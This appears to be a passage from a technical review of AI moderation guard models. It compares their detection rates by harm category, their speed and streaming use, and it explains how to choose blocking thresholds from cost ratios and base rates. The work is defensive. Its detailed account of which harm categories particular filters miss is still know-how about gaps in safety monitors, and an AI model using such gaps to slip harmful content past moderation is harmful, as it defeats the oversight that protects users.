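The generative guard models differ more from one another than they do, as a group, from omni-moderation, OpenAI's fixed-output service. Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse than omni-moderation on prompts and clearly better on responses, while Qwen3Guard did far better than both. The base model and training data evidently matter more than whether the score comes from a token or a separate output.

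All these figures are for verdicts at a single threshold, which can understate how well a system's scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2B flagged only 18.3 percent of harmful prompts, but it flagged none of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold might have caught many more harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B would have flagged 82.3 percent of harmful prompts in loose mode. The threshold doesn't explain the results for omni-moderation and Llama Guard 4, because they missed more harmful prompts than the top three systems and raised more false alarms.

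The false alarm rates are probably lower than they would be in a real product, because the team included only clearly harmful and clearly harmless texts. Also, with 300 harmless prompts, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 percent.

Times and costs depend heavily on how the models run. Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian ran on a local GPU, one prompt at a time, while the times for the other three include sending the request over the internet. Running Qwen3Guard with 512 prompts at once on a cheaper GPU cut its cost from 13 cents to about 0.4 cents per 1,000 prompts.

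The share of harmful prompts flagged varies widely by category:

| Category | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-120b | Granite Guardian | omni-moderation | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 85% | 75% | 83% | 76% | 42% |
| Scams and manipulation | 93% | 96% | 94% | 38% | 50% |
| Privacy | 93% | 98% | 93% | 46% | 69% |
| Cybercrime | 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Physical harm | 98% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 87% |
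| Sexual content | 100% | 92% | 99% | 68% | 80% |
| Cheating, plagiarism and spam | 88% | 82% | 83% | 47% | 47% |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats | 100% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 77% |
| Other illegal activities | 98% | 98% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Self-harm | 91% | 93% | 81% | 87% | 64% |
| Harm to minors | 99% | 98% | 99% | 95% | 87% |

With 100 prompts per category, differences of a few points mean little. A prompt counts as detected if the system flags it for any reason, so the table doesn't show whether the system would have named the right category.

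OpenAI's service did worst on scams, privacy and cheating, and its 2023 category list covered none of them. Without those three, its average rises from 74 to 85 percent, compared with 96 percent for Qwen3Guard. The missing categories therefore account for about half the gap.

Microsoft's Azure filter is an even clearer example of how a fixed-output classifier can be very good at detecting the harms its developer chose but miss most instances of other harms. It has four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In a single run, it flagged 90 percent of the hate speech, more than any of the five systems above, but only 13 percent of the privacy violations and 7 percent of the cybercrime.

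Llama Guard 4 also has gaps, particularly for hate speech, cheating and scams. An operator could try to close them by adding a category for scams or rewriting the one for hate, which isn't possible with OpenAI's service or Azure's. *BELLS-O* doesn't test this; it ran the guard models in their native formats, presumably with the standard taxonomy in the prompt. When it added its own taxonomy to the prompt for gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 95.5 to 93.6 percent, so more detailed instructions don't always help.

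### Can a much smaller encoder do as well?

Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with generative guard models that have at least 23 times as many parameters. The table gives average F1. The last column leaves out SafeRLHF, one of the four response datasets.

| Model | Prompts | Responses | Responses without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.886 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.880 | 0.824 | 0.885 |
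| GLiGuard 0.3B | 0.877 | 0.827 | 0.821 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.825 | 0.708 | 0.803 |

WildGuard is the most useful comparison because GLiGuard was trained on the same data, apart from the labels by GPT-4.1. The two classify prompts almost equally well. A small encoder can evidently learn from this data most of what a 7-billion-parameter language model learns about harmful prompts.

On responses, GLiGuard is competitive with the other models only because of SafeRLHF, where it scored 0.845 and none of the others exceeded 0.705. The other models' figures are identical to those in Qwen's report, so Zaratiana and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the models. If so, differences in the test items or F1 calculation could explain part of GLiGuard's lead on SafeRLHF. On XSTest, which includes harmless texts that look harmful, GLiGuard scored 0.743 and WildGuard scored 0.947.

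The error analysis also suggests that GLiGuard reacts to individual words more than the larger models do. It labelled "Her email inbox." a privacy violation and flagged a question about family gatherings as hate.

By default, GLiGuard flags a text if its safe-or-unsafe output is "unsafe" or if any harm category applies. Compared with using the safe-or-unsafe output alone, this raised average F1 on prompts from 0.870 to 0.877. But the whole gain came from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts and so can't reveal false alarms. On the three datasets that include harmless prompts, average F1 fell from 0.820 to 0.806. Each extra category is another chance to flag a harmless text, and the same risk arises when an operator takes the maximum of several category scores.

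Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard is up to 17 times as fast as Qwen3Guard 8B:

| Model | Time for 64 tokens | Time for 1,024 tokens | Texts per second in batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 26 ms | 73 ms | 253 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 85 ms | 314 ms | 20 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 426 ms | 486 ms | 19 |

Much of this gap is the time spent generating the answer. ShieldGemma is more than three times the size of Qwen3Guard but took a fifth of the time on short texts, because its answer is a single token. Qwen3Guard generates about 12 tokens, by Ovalle and colleagues' count, or about 35 milliseconds per token here. An operator who adds "Safety:" to the prompt and reads the next token needs only one step, so Qwen3Guard's time on a short text could be close to GLiGuard's. Getting the harm categories would then take further steps, whereas GLiGuard's single run includes them.

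The software also favoured GLiGuard, because Zaratiana and colleagues ran the generative models with a standard library rather than software built to serve them quickly. *BELLS-O* used such software, on a faster GPU, and measured 190 milliseconds per prompt for the same Qwen3Guard model. GLiGuard's advantage is more convincing for large volumes, where model size matters more. In batches of 16, it processed 13 times as many texts per second as ShieldGemma, even though neither writes long answers.

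### Two versions of Qwen3Guard

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the generative version of Qwen3Guard and Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both use Qwen3 models of the same sizes and the same harm policy, and Alibaba tested them on the same datasets. The table gives the average F1 of the 8-billion-parameter models, using whichever of strict and loose mode did better on each dataset:

| Test | Generative | Stream |
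|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| English responses | 0.839 | 0.811 |
| Chinese prompts | 0.851 | 0.844 |
| Chinese responses | 0.871 | 0.850 |
| Multilingual prompts | 0.850 | 0.827 |
| Multilingual responses | 0.776 | 0.758 |

Stream is behind on every test, but by less than 0.03. The gap is larger for the smallest models, at around 0.10 on multilingual prompts.

The comparison is fairer for prompts than for responses, because both versions process the whole prompt before giving a verdict. For responses, Stream has to judge each token from the text so far. To reduce false alarms, it flags a response only when it classifies two tokens in a row as controversial or unsafe. In a long response, this can still happen by mistake at hundreds of points, and a later sentence that makes the text harmless comes too late to prevent the flag. The slightly larger gap on English and Chinese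 responses may therefore come from streaming rather than from the fixed outputs.

The training labels differ too. Stream needs a label for every token of a response, which Alibaba produced automatically:

1. Cut a harmful response off after a given token and have several language models continue it.
2. Have the generative Qwen3Guard classify the completed responses. The token passes this test if at least 85 percent of them are controversial or unsafe.
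3. Ask a larger Qwen model whether the text up to that token is already unsafe, ignoring what might follow.
4. Find the first token that passes both tests. Give it and all later tokens the response's original label, and treat the earlier ones as safe.

Stream therefore learned partly from the generative version's verdicts, including its mistakes, which makes it harder for Stream to outperform that version. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the results which kind of output is inherently more accurate. They do show that trained outputs can replace a written verdict without much loss of accuracy. We can learn little about the scores from these results, since F1 depends only on the verdicts.

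Stream's main advantage is that it can stop a harmful reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 replies, and Stream's first flag fell within that sentence about 86 percent of the time. Replies that included the chatbot's reasoning were harder. In 569 of these, Stream detected the harmful content within the first 128 tokens about two thirds of the time.

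A generative guard model can also check a reply as it grows, but it needs to generate a new verdict each time. Alibaba simulated this by resubmitting the whole reply after every 32 tokens. A 512-token reply therefore requires 16 checks, which process 4,352 reply tokens in total, compared with 512 for Stream. Prefix caching would avoid most of the repetition, but each check would still process the instructions at the end of the prompt and produce a verdict.

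### Choosing between the approaches

An existing classifier with an output for each category is usually the simpler choice when its categories match the product's policy, because it scores every category in one run and the operator can set a separate threshold for each. A prompted guard model is a better fit when the policy is unusual or likely to change.

| | Prompted guard model (Llama Guard) | Fixed outputs (OpenAI's service, Qwen3Guard-Stream) | Labels in an encoder's input (GLiGuard) |
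|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | From 18% (ShieldGemma 2B) to 95% (Qwen3Guard 8B) of harmful prompts caught in *BELLS-O* | Slightly below the generative version for Qwen3Guard; poor on harms outside the categories | Close to 7B and 8B models on prompts; more false alarms on harmless text that looks harmful |
| Category detail | Needs a search over possible lists, or one run per category | One score per category from a single run | One score per category from a single run |
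| New categories without retraining | Yes, by editing the prompt, with varying accuracy | No | Possible in principle, but untested |
| Computation | One run of a large model for the verdict, more for categories | One run of a model of any size | One run of a small model |
| Streaming use | A new verdict for each check | Token by token, if trained for it | A complete new run for each check |
| Access to scores | Requires the model itself or an API with log-probabilities | Usually returned directly, though Azure gives only severity grades | Available directly from the open model |

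## How should thresholds be set?

If a guard model's score is a calibrated probability, the operator can calculate the right threshold from how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed harm. Otherwise, the operator has to find the threshold by testing on labelled conversations.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful. Blocking the message is a false alarm with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FA. Allowing it is a miss with probability p, at a cost of C_M. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

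(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and points out that it can be best to act as if the less probable outcome is true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 0.1, and at 99 times it is 0.01. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't need to put an absolute value on either mistake. The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 for a cybersecurity tool implies that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and a threshold of 0.2 for a mental-health platform implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

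Correct decisions can also have costs, which Elkan's general formula subtracts from the costs of the corresponding errors. Suppose that a miss costs 20 and that a human reviews every flagged message at a cost of 5. A false alarm then costs 5 more than correctly allowing the message, and a miss costs 15 more than correctly flagging it, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. Ignoring the cost of reviewing correctly flagged messages would give 5 / (5 + 20) = 0.20.

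### Harms of different severity

With several harm categories, the operator compares the expected cost of each action over all the classes, as in the lecture slides on cost-sensitive learning from SLDS LMU, a group at the University of Munich. If p_k is the probability of category k and C_k is the cost of missing it, the rule is to block when

Σ p_k × C_k > P(benign) × C_FA

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed insult or privacy violation costs 2, and missed help with a biological weapon costs 1,000.

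| Message | Probabilities | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | insult 0.30, benign 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | allow |
| B | biological weapon 0.01, benign 0.99 | 10.00 | 0.99 | block |
| C | insult 0.25, privacy 0.25, benign 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | block |

The operator should block message B and allow message A, even though B is 30 times less likely to be harmful. Applying the cost rule to one category at a time gives a threshold of 1/3 for insults and privacy violations and about 0.001 for biological weapons. These thresholds give the right decision for A and B but wrongly allow C, because neither of its categories reaches 1/3. Separate thresholds are therefore only approximate when the probability of harm is spread over several categories.

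If several categories can apply at once and their costs add up, the sum on the left still gives the expected cost of allowing the message, even when the inclusion probabilities total more than one. However, the benign probability has to come from the "safe" token, not the complement rule.

A threshold of 0.001 also requires the model to distinguish a probability of 0.0005 from one of 0.002. Checking that it can would take thousands of labelled conversations, and few operators have that many for a rare harm. For the most serious categories, it may be better to send low-scoring cases to a second check than to block them.

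### Two thresholds and a second check

Suppose a second check always reaches the right answer and adds a loss of r. Checking has the lowest expected loss when r is less than both p × C_M and (1 − p) × C_FA, that is, when p is between r / C_M and 1 − r / C_FA. If C_M is 20 for a miss, C_FA is 5 for a false alarm and r is 1, the operator should allow messages with p below 0.05, block those with p above 0.80 and check the rest. Without the check, the single threshold would be 0.20.

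*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a guardrail with two thresholds. The guardrail blocks prompts that score above the upper threshold. If a prompt scores between the two, the chatbot answers it and the guardrail checks the answer, which may show whether an ambiguous question led to anything harmful.

The second check can also be a larger model. *PGuard*, the Alibaba paper from November 2026, describes a guard that reads a chatbot's internal activations instead of label tokens. On its own, the guard blocked 0.215 percent of responses to Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. When it sent only the content it flagged to the guard model YuFeng-XGuard for a final decision, the rate fell to 0.056 percent. On a jailbreak test, recall stayed at 95.2 percent and precision rose from 95.2 to 98.3 percent. That test may have been very small, since the percentages would fit 62 harmful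 items, with false alarms falling from three to one.

In this arrangement the second model runs only on content the first one flags, so it can correct the first model's false alarms but not its misses. The first model's threshold should therefore be lower than if that model made the final decision.

### When harm is rare

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. A million prompts then include 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones, and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent produces 999 false alarms. At that false positive rate on ToxicChat, Hu and colleagues found that Llama Guard caught 5.25 percent of toxic prompts and that MULI, their detector based on a chatbot's own first-token probabilities, caught 42.54 percent. With those detection rates, Llama Guard would raise about 53 correct alarms and MULI about 425, so about 5 percent of Llama Guard's alarms would be right, compared with about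 30 percent of MULI's.

The same calculation for looser limits gives:

| False positive rate | MULI: harmful prompts caught | MULI: alarms that are right | Llama Guard: harmful prompts caught | Llama Guard: alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 1.0% | 90.9% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 81.2% | 7.5% | 49.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 42.5% | 29.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

Each stricter limit makes MULI's alarms much more reliable. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.1 percent makes Llama Guard miss nine tenths of the harmful prompts it caught before, and its alarms become hardly more reliable, because correct and false alarms fall by nearly the same factor.

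A threshold can be right even if most of the messages it flags are harmless. If missing a harmful message is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it is worth blocking a message that has only a 1 percent chance of being harmful. But this rule applies to each message, and the share of flagged messages that are harmful is an average that includes the most obvious cases. Messages just above the threshold are usually less likely to be harmful than that average suggests.

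Rarity also changes what a score means. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability that is correct when a share b of texts is harmful to a population where the share is b′. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the adjustment is

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose an operator calibrates a guard model on a test set in which 40 percent of texts are harmful, then uses it on traffic in which 0.1 percent are. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. Adjusting for the lower rate of harm reduces those odds to 0.0135, a probability of 1.3 percent. To block only messages that are more likely harmful than not, the operator would need a threshold of 0.9985 on the original score.

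This adjustment assumes that both populations contain the same kinds of harmful and harmless texts. Many benchmarks include harmless texts that look harmful, so ordinary traffic is often easier to classify. PGuard's versions flagged 6.1 to 15.4 percent of harmless queries on two such benchmarks, but 3.7 to 5.1 percent of queries from Alpaca and WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Even a 3.7 percent rate produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. If one query in 1,000 were harmful and PGuard caught every one, fewer than 3 percent of the queries it flagged would be harmful.

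### Finding a threshold by testing

Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically when a model ranks examples well but gives probabilities that are too extreme, as guard models often do. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) does this by computing the total misclassification cost of each candidate threshold on a validation set and choosing the threshold with the lowest total.

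The validation set usually contains a far higher share of harmful conversations than real traffic, so the operator has to reweight the errors. Suppose the set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, only one real conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the operator considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Threshold | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Cost on the validation set | Cost per 1,000 real conversations |
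|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2,525 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 1% | 5,005 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 0.1% | 10,000.5 | 21 |

Without reweighting, the operator would choose 0.5, which costs almost three times as much in real use as 0.9.

Operators who can't agree on how to weigh missed harms against false alarms can set a limit on false alarms instead. They score a large sample of harmless conversations and choose the threshold that only the permitted share of them exceeds. A limit of 0.1 percent allows only five false alarms in 5,000 conversations, so a smaller sample would give a very rough estimate. Ordinary traffic is a good source because most of it is harmless, and a reviewer only needs to check the highest-scoring conversations for actual harm.

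### One threshold or one per category

OpenGuardrails, the open-source platform that Wang and Li describe, has one adjustable threshold on the "unsafe" probability. The operator can set it for each request and choose which harm categories are active. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example thresholds, labelled low, medium and high. But they also use "high" for a sensitivity setting that catches more, which requires a lower threshold, so an operator should check which meaning the software uses. The examples also cover a narrow range of views about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Even 0.3, the lowest, suits an operator who considers a miss only 2.3 times as bad.

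With Llama Guard 3, the operator can switch a category off by leaving it out of the prompt. This is like giving the category a threshold that no score can reach, but leaving it out may also affect the scores for the remaining categories.

Prompts and responses need separate thresholds as well. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's evaluation of cybersecurity risks, Llama Guard wrongly blocked 2 percent of borderline cybersecurity requests when it filtered only responses and 10 percent when it also filtered prompts. If using both filters causes more false alarms than the operator allows, raising the prompt threshold is less drastic than removing the prompt filter.

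PGuard has the most detailed threshold settings of these systems. It covers 29 harm categories and flags a text if any category's probability reaches that category's threshold. Alibaba tuned the thresholds on held-out data, separately for each model, for prompts and responses, and for inputs with and without images. They range from 10 to 99 percent. So many are exactly 10 percent that this was probably the lowest value Alibaba tried.

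The next table shows some of the thresholds for text prompts in three versions of PGuard. All three read the same chatbot, Qwen3 8B. The first scores each position on its own, while the other two keep a summary of earlier tokens.

| Category | Each position alone | Recurrent summary | Moving-average summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug crimes | 36% | 83% | 25% |
| Dangerous weapons | 54% | 61% | 65% |
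| Abusive curses | 66% | 73% | 42% |
| Threats and intimidation | 10% | 10% | 10% |

These values don't reflect how serious each harm is. In every version, the threshold for dangerous weapons, which include chemical and biological agents, is much higher than the threshold for threats, and in one version it is also higher than the threshold for cursing. The thresholds probably compensate for scores that run too high or too low in particular categories. An operator who considers some harms more important would need to retune the thresholds to give those harms more weight.

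False alarms from separate thresholds also add up. If each of fourteen categories flags 0.1 percent of harmless texts, together they can flag up to 1.4 percent. An operator with an overall limit of 0.1 percent has to divide it among the categories, perhaps giving a larger share to the most serious ones. Each threshold also needs its own labelled examples. With 20 examples of self-harm, moving the threshold past one example changes the measured recall by five percentage points.

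### Training a model to score severity

The "unsafe" probability measures how confident the model is that a text breaks the rules, not how serious the violation is, so changing the threshold may not make a policy stricter or looser in the intended way. For example, a plain insult might score 0.99 and an ambiguous question about explosives 0.60. An operator who raises the threshold to 0.9 to tolerate mild harms would still block the insult but would now allow the question.

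Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, address this by training Qwen3 8B to write a severity score from 0 to 100, along with a harm category and its reasoning. They created the training scores and the model in four steps:

1. A large language model scores each training text using a written rubric, with 20 points for each of five severity levels.
2. A formula moves the score into the range that fits the text's existing label, 0 to 40 for safe texts and 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A score of 70 becomes 28 if the label is "safe" and 82 if it is "unsafe".
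3. The guard model learns to reproduce the reasoning, category and score.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards it for naming the right category and for writing a score close to the target.

The operator then blocks texts that score at least 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one or 60 under a loose one, or tunes these thresholds on labelled examples. The score isn't a probability, so the cost rule doesn't apply to it directly.

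To test the model, Ding and colleagues collected 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses. A language model labeled their severity, and human annotators checked and corrected the labels. The strict policy counts everything above benign as harmful, the moderate policy counts everything above low severity, and the loose policy counts only the top two levels. For Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, they tuned a separate threshold on the "unsafe" probability for each policy. They gave GPT-5 the rubric for each policy in its prompt. The table gives F1 in percent, and the last row is calculated from the share of harmful items under each policy.

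| Model | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
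| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

FlexGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard is largest for prompts under the loose policy, where severity matters most. Qwen3Guard's F1 drops from the strict policy to the loose one partly because F1 tends to fall when fewer items count as harmful. Under the strict policy, Llama Guard 3 gets exactly the scores it would get by flagging everything, so the tuning probably set its threshold so low that it flagged almost every text. An operator who tunes for F1 should also check the false positive rate.

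The test favours FlexGuard, which was trained with the same kind of severity rubric as the test labels. On public benchmarks with ordinary safe-or-unsafe labels, its average F1 on prompts was 84.0, the same as Qwen3Guard's in loose mode. Ding and colleagues also trained a version only on safe-or-unsafe labels and tested it with tuned thresholds. That version's average F1 on prompts across the three policies was 64.3, compared with 81.8 for FlexGuard, which is better evidence for severity training.

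### Retraining instead of moving the threshold

A threshold can only choose among the trade-offs that a model's scores allow. In October 2026, a study of harmful videos compared threshold tuning with changing the training itself. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer "true" or "false" for each of six harm categories. Their reinforcement learning reward is

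TP / (TP + α × FP + β × FN)

where TP counts correct labels, FP false alarms and FN misses. The operator sets a target ratio of misses to false alarms. If the model misses too much relative to the target, the training procedure raises β, the penalty for misses, and lowers α by the same amount. If it raises too many false alarms, the procedure does the opposite.

For the comparison, Yang and colleagues varied the threshold on the renormalised probability of "true" for each category, using two models trained without this adjustment. One had only a single pass of supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had reinforcement learning with fixed penalties.

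| Method | Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | threshold 0.1 | 75.8% | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | threshold 0.9 | 80.3% | 28.6% |
| Fixed penalties | threshold 0.1 | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Fixed penalties | threshold 0.9 | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| Adaptive penalties | target ratio 0.2 | 66.3% | 86.6% |
| Adaptive penalties | target ratio 0.5 | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| Adaptive penalties | target ratio 5 | 78.6% | 67.6% |

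Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 had almost no effect on the model with fixed penalties, so nearly all its scores must have been below 0.1 or above 0.9. The model reasons before it answers, and reasoning also pushes scores towards 0 and 1 in text classifiers. Retraining with different targets, by contrast, changed recall by 19 percentage points.

The comparison doesn't rule out a better threshold. Yang and colleagues used the same threshold for all six categories and tried none below 0.1 or above 0.9, although most scores fell in those two ranges. The fine-tuned model was also a weak baseline, since two more passes over the training data improved it greatly.

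Retraining to adjust strictness takes a lot of resources and is inexact. A target ratio of 0.2 produced an actual ratio of 0.31, and a target of 5 produced 1.75. In a separate run with a target for each category, recall for extremist content rose from 79 to 95 percent, but precision fell from 80 to 32 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore advise training several versions and choosing among them using labelled data that resembles real use. For most operators, trying thresholds on the logit difference is a sensible first step.

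### When to choose the threshold again

A threshold is valid only for the system and traffic on which the operator chose it. Several changes can make it wrong:

- **Prompt.** New wording or a different answer format can shift every score, even if the policy stays the same.
- **Taxonomy.** Adding a category can raise the "unsafe" score of a text that the old list permitted.
- **Model version.** A new version can need very different thresholds, as PGuard's values for drug crimes show.
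- **Scoring formula.** Switching from raw to renormalised scores, or from the maximum of the category scores to their sum, changes the scale.
- **Traffic.** Hu and colleagues found that 71.5 percent of toxic prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M scored above 0.5 on OpenAI's moderation API, but only 14.9 percent of those in ToxicChat did.

Some changes to the score formula allow the operator to convert the threshold exactly. For example, if the operator applies a temperature of 2 to a renormalised two-label score, changing the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 keeps every decision the same. No such conversion exists between raw and renormalised scores, because the probability the model gives to tokens other than the two labels varies between conversations.

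For other changes, the operator can run the old and new systems on the same labelled conversations and choose the threshold again. Until labels are ready, it is reasonable to set the new threshold so that the new system flags the same share of traffic as the old one. For example, if the old system flagged 500 of 100,000 recent conversations, the new one should flag 500 of the same 100,000. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but the new system may flag different conversations, so someone should read a sample of those on which the two systems disagree.
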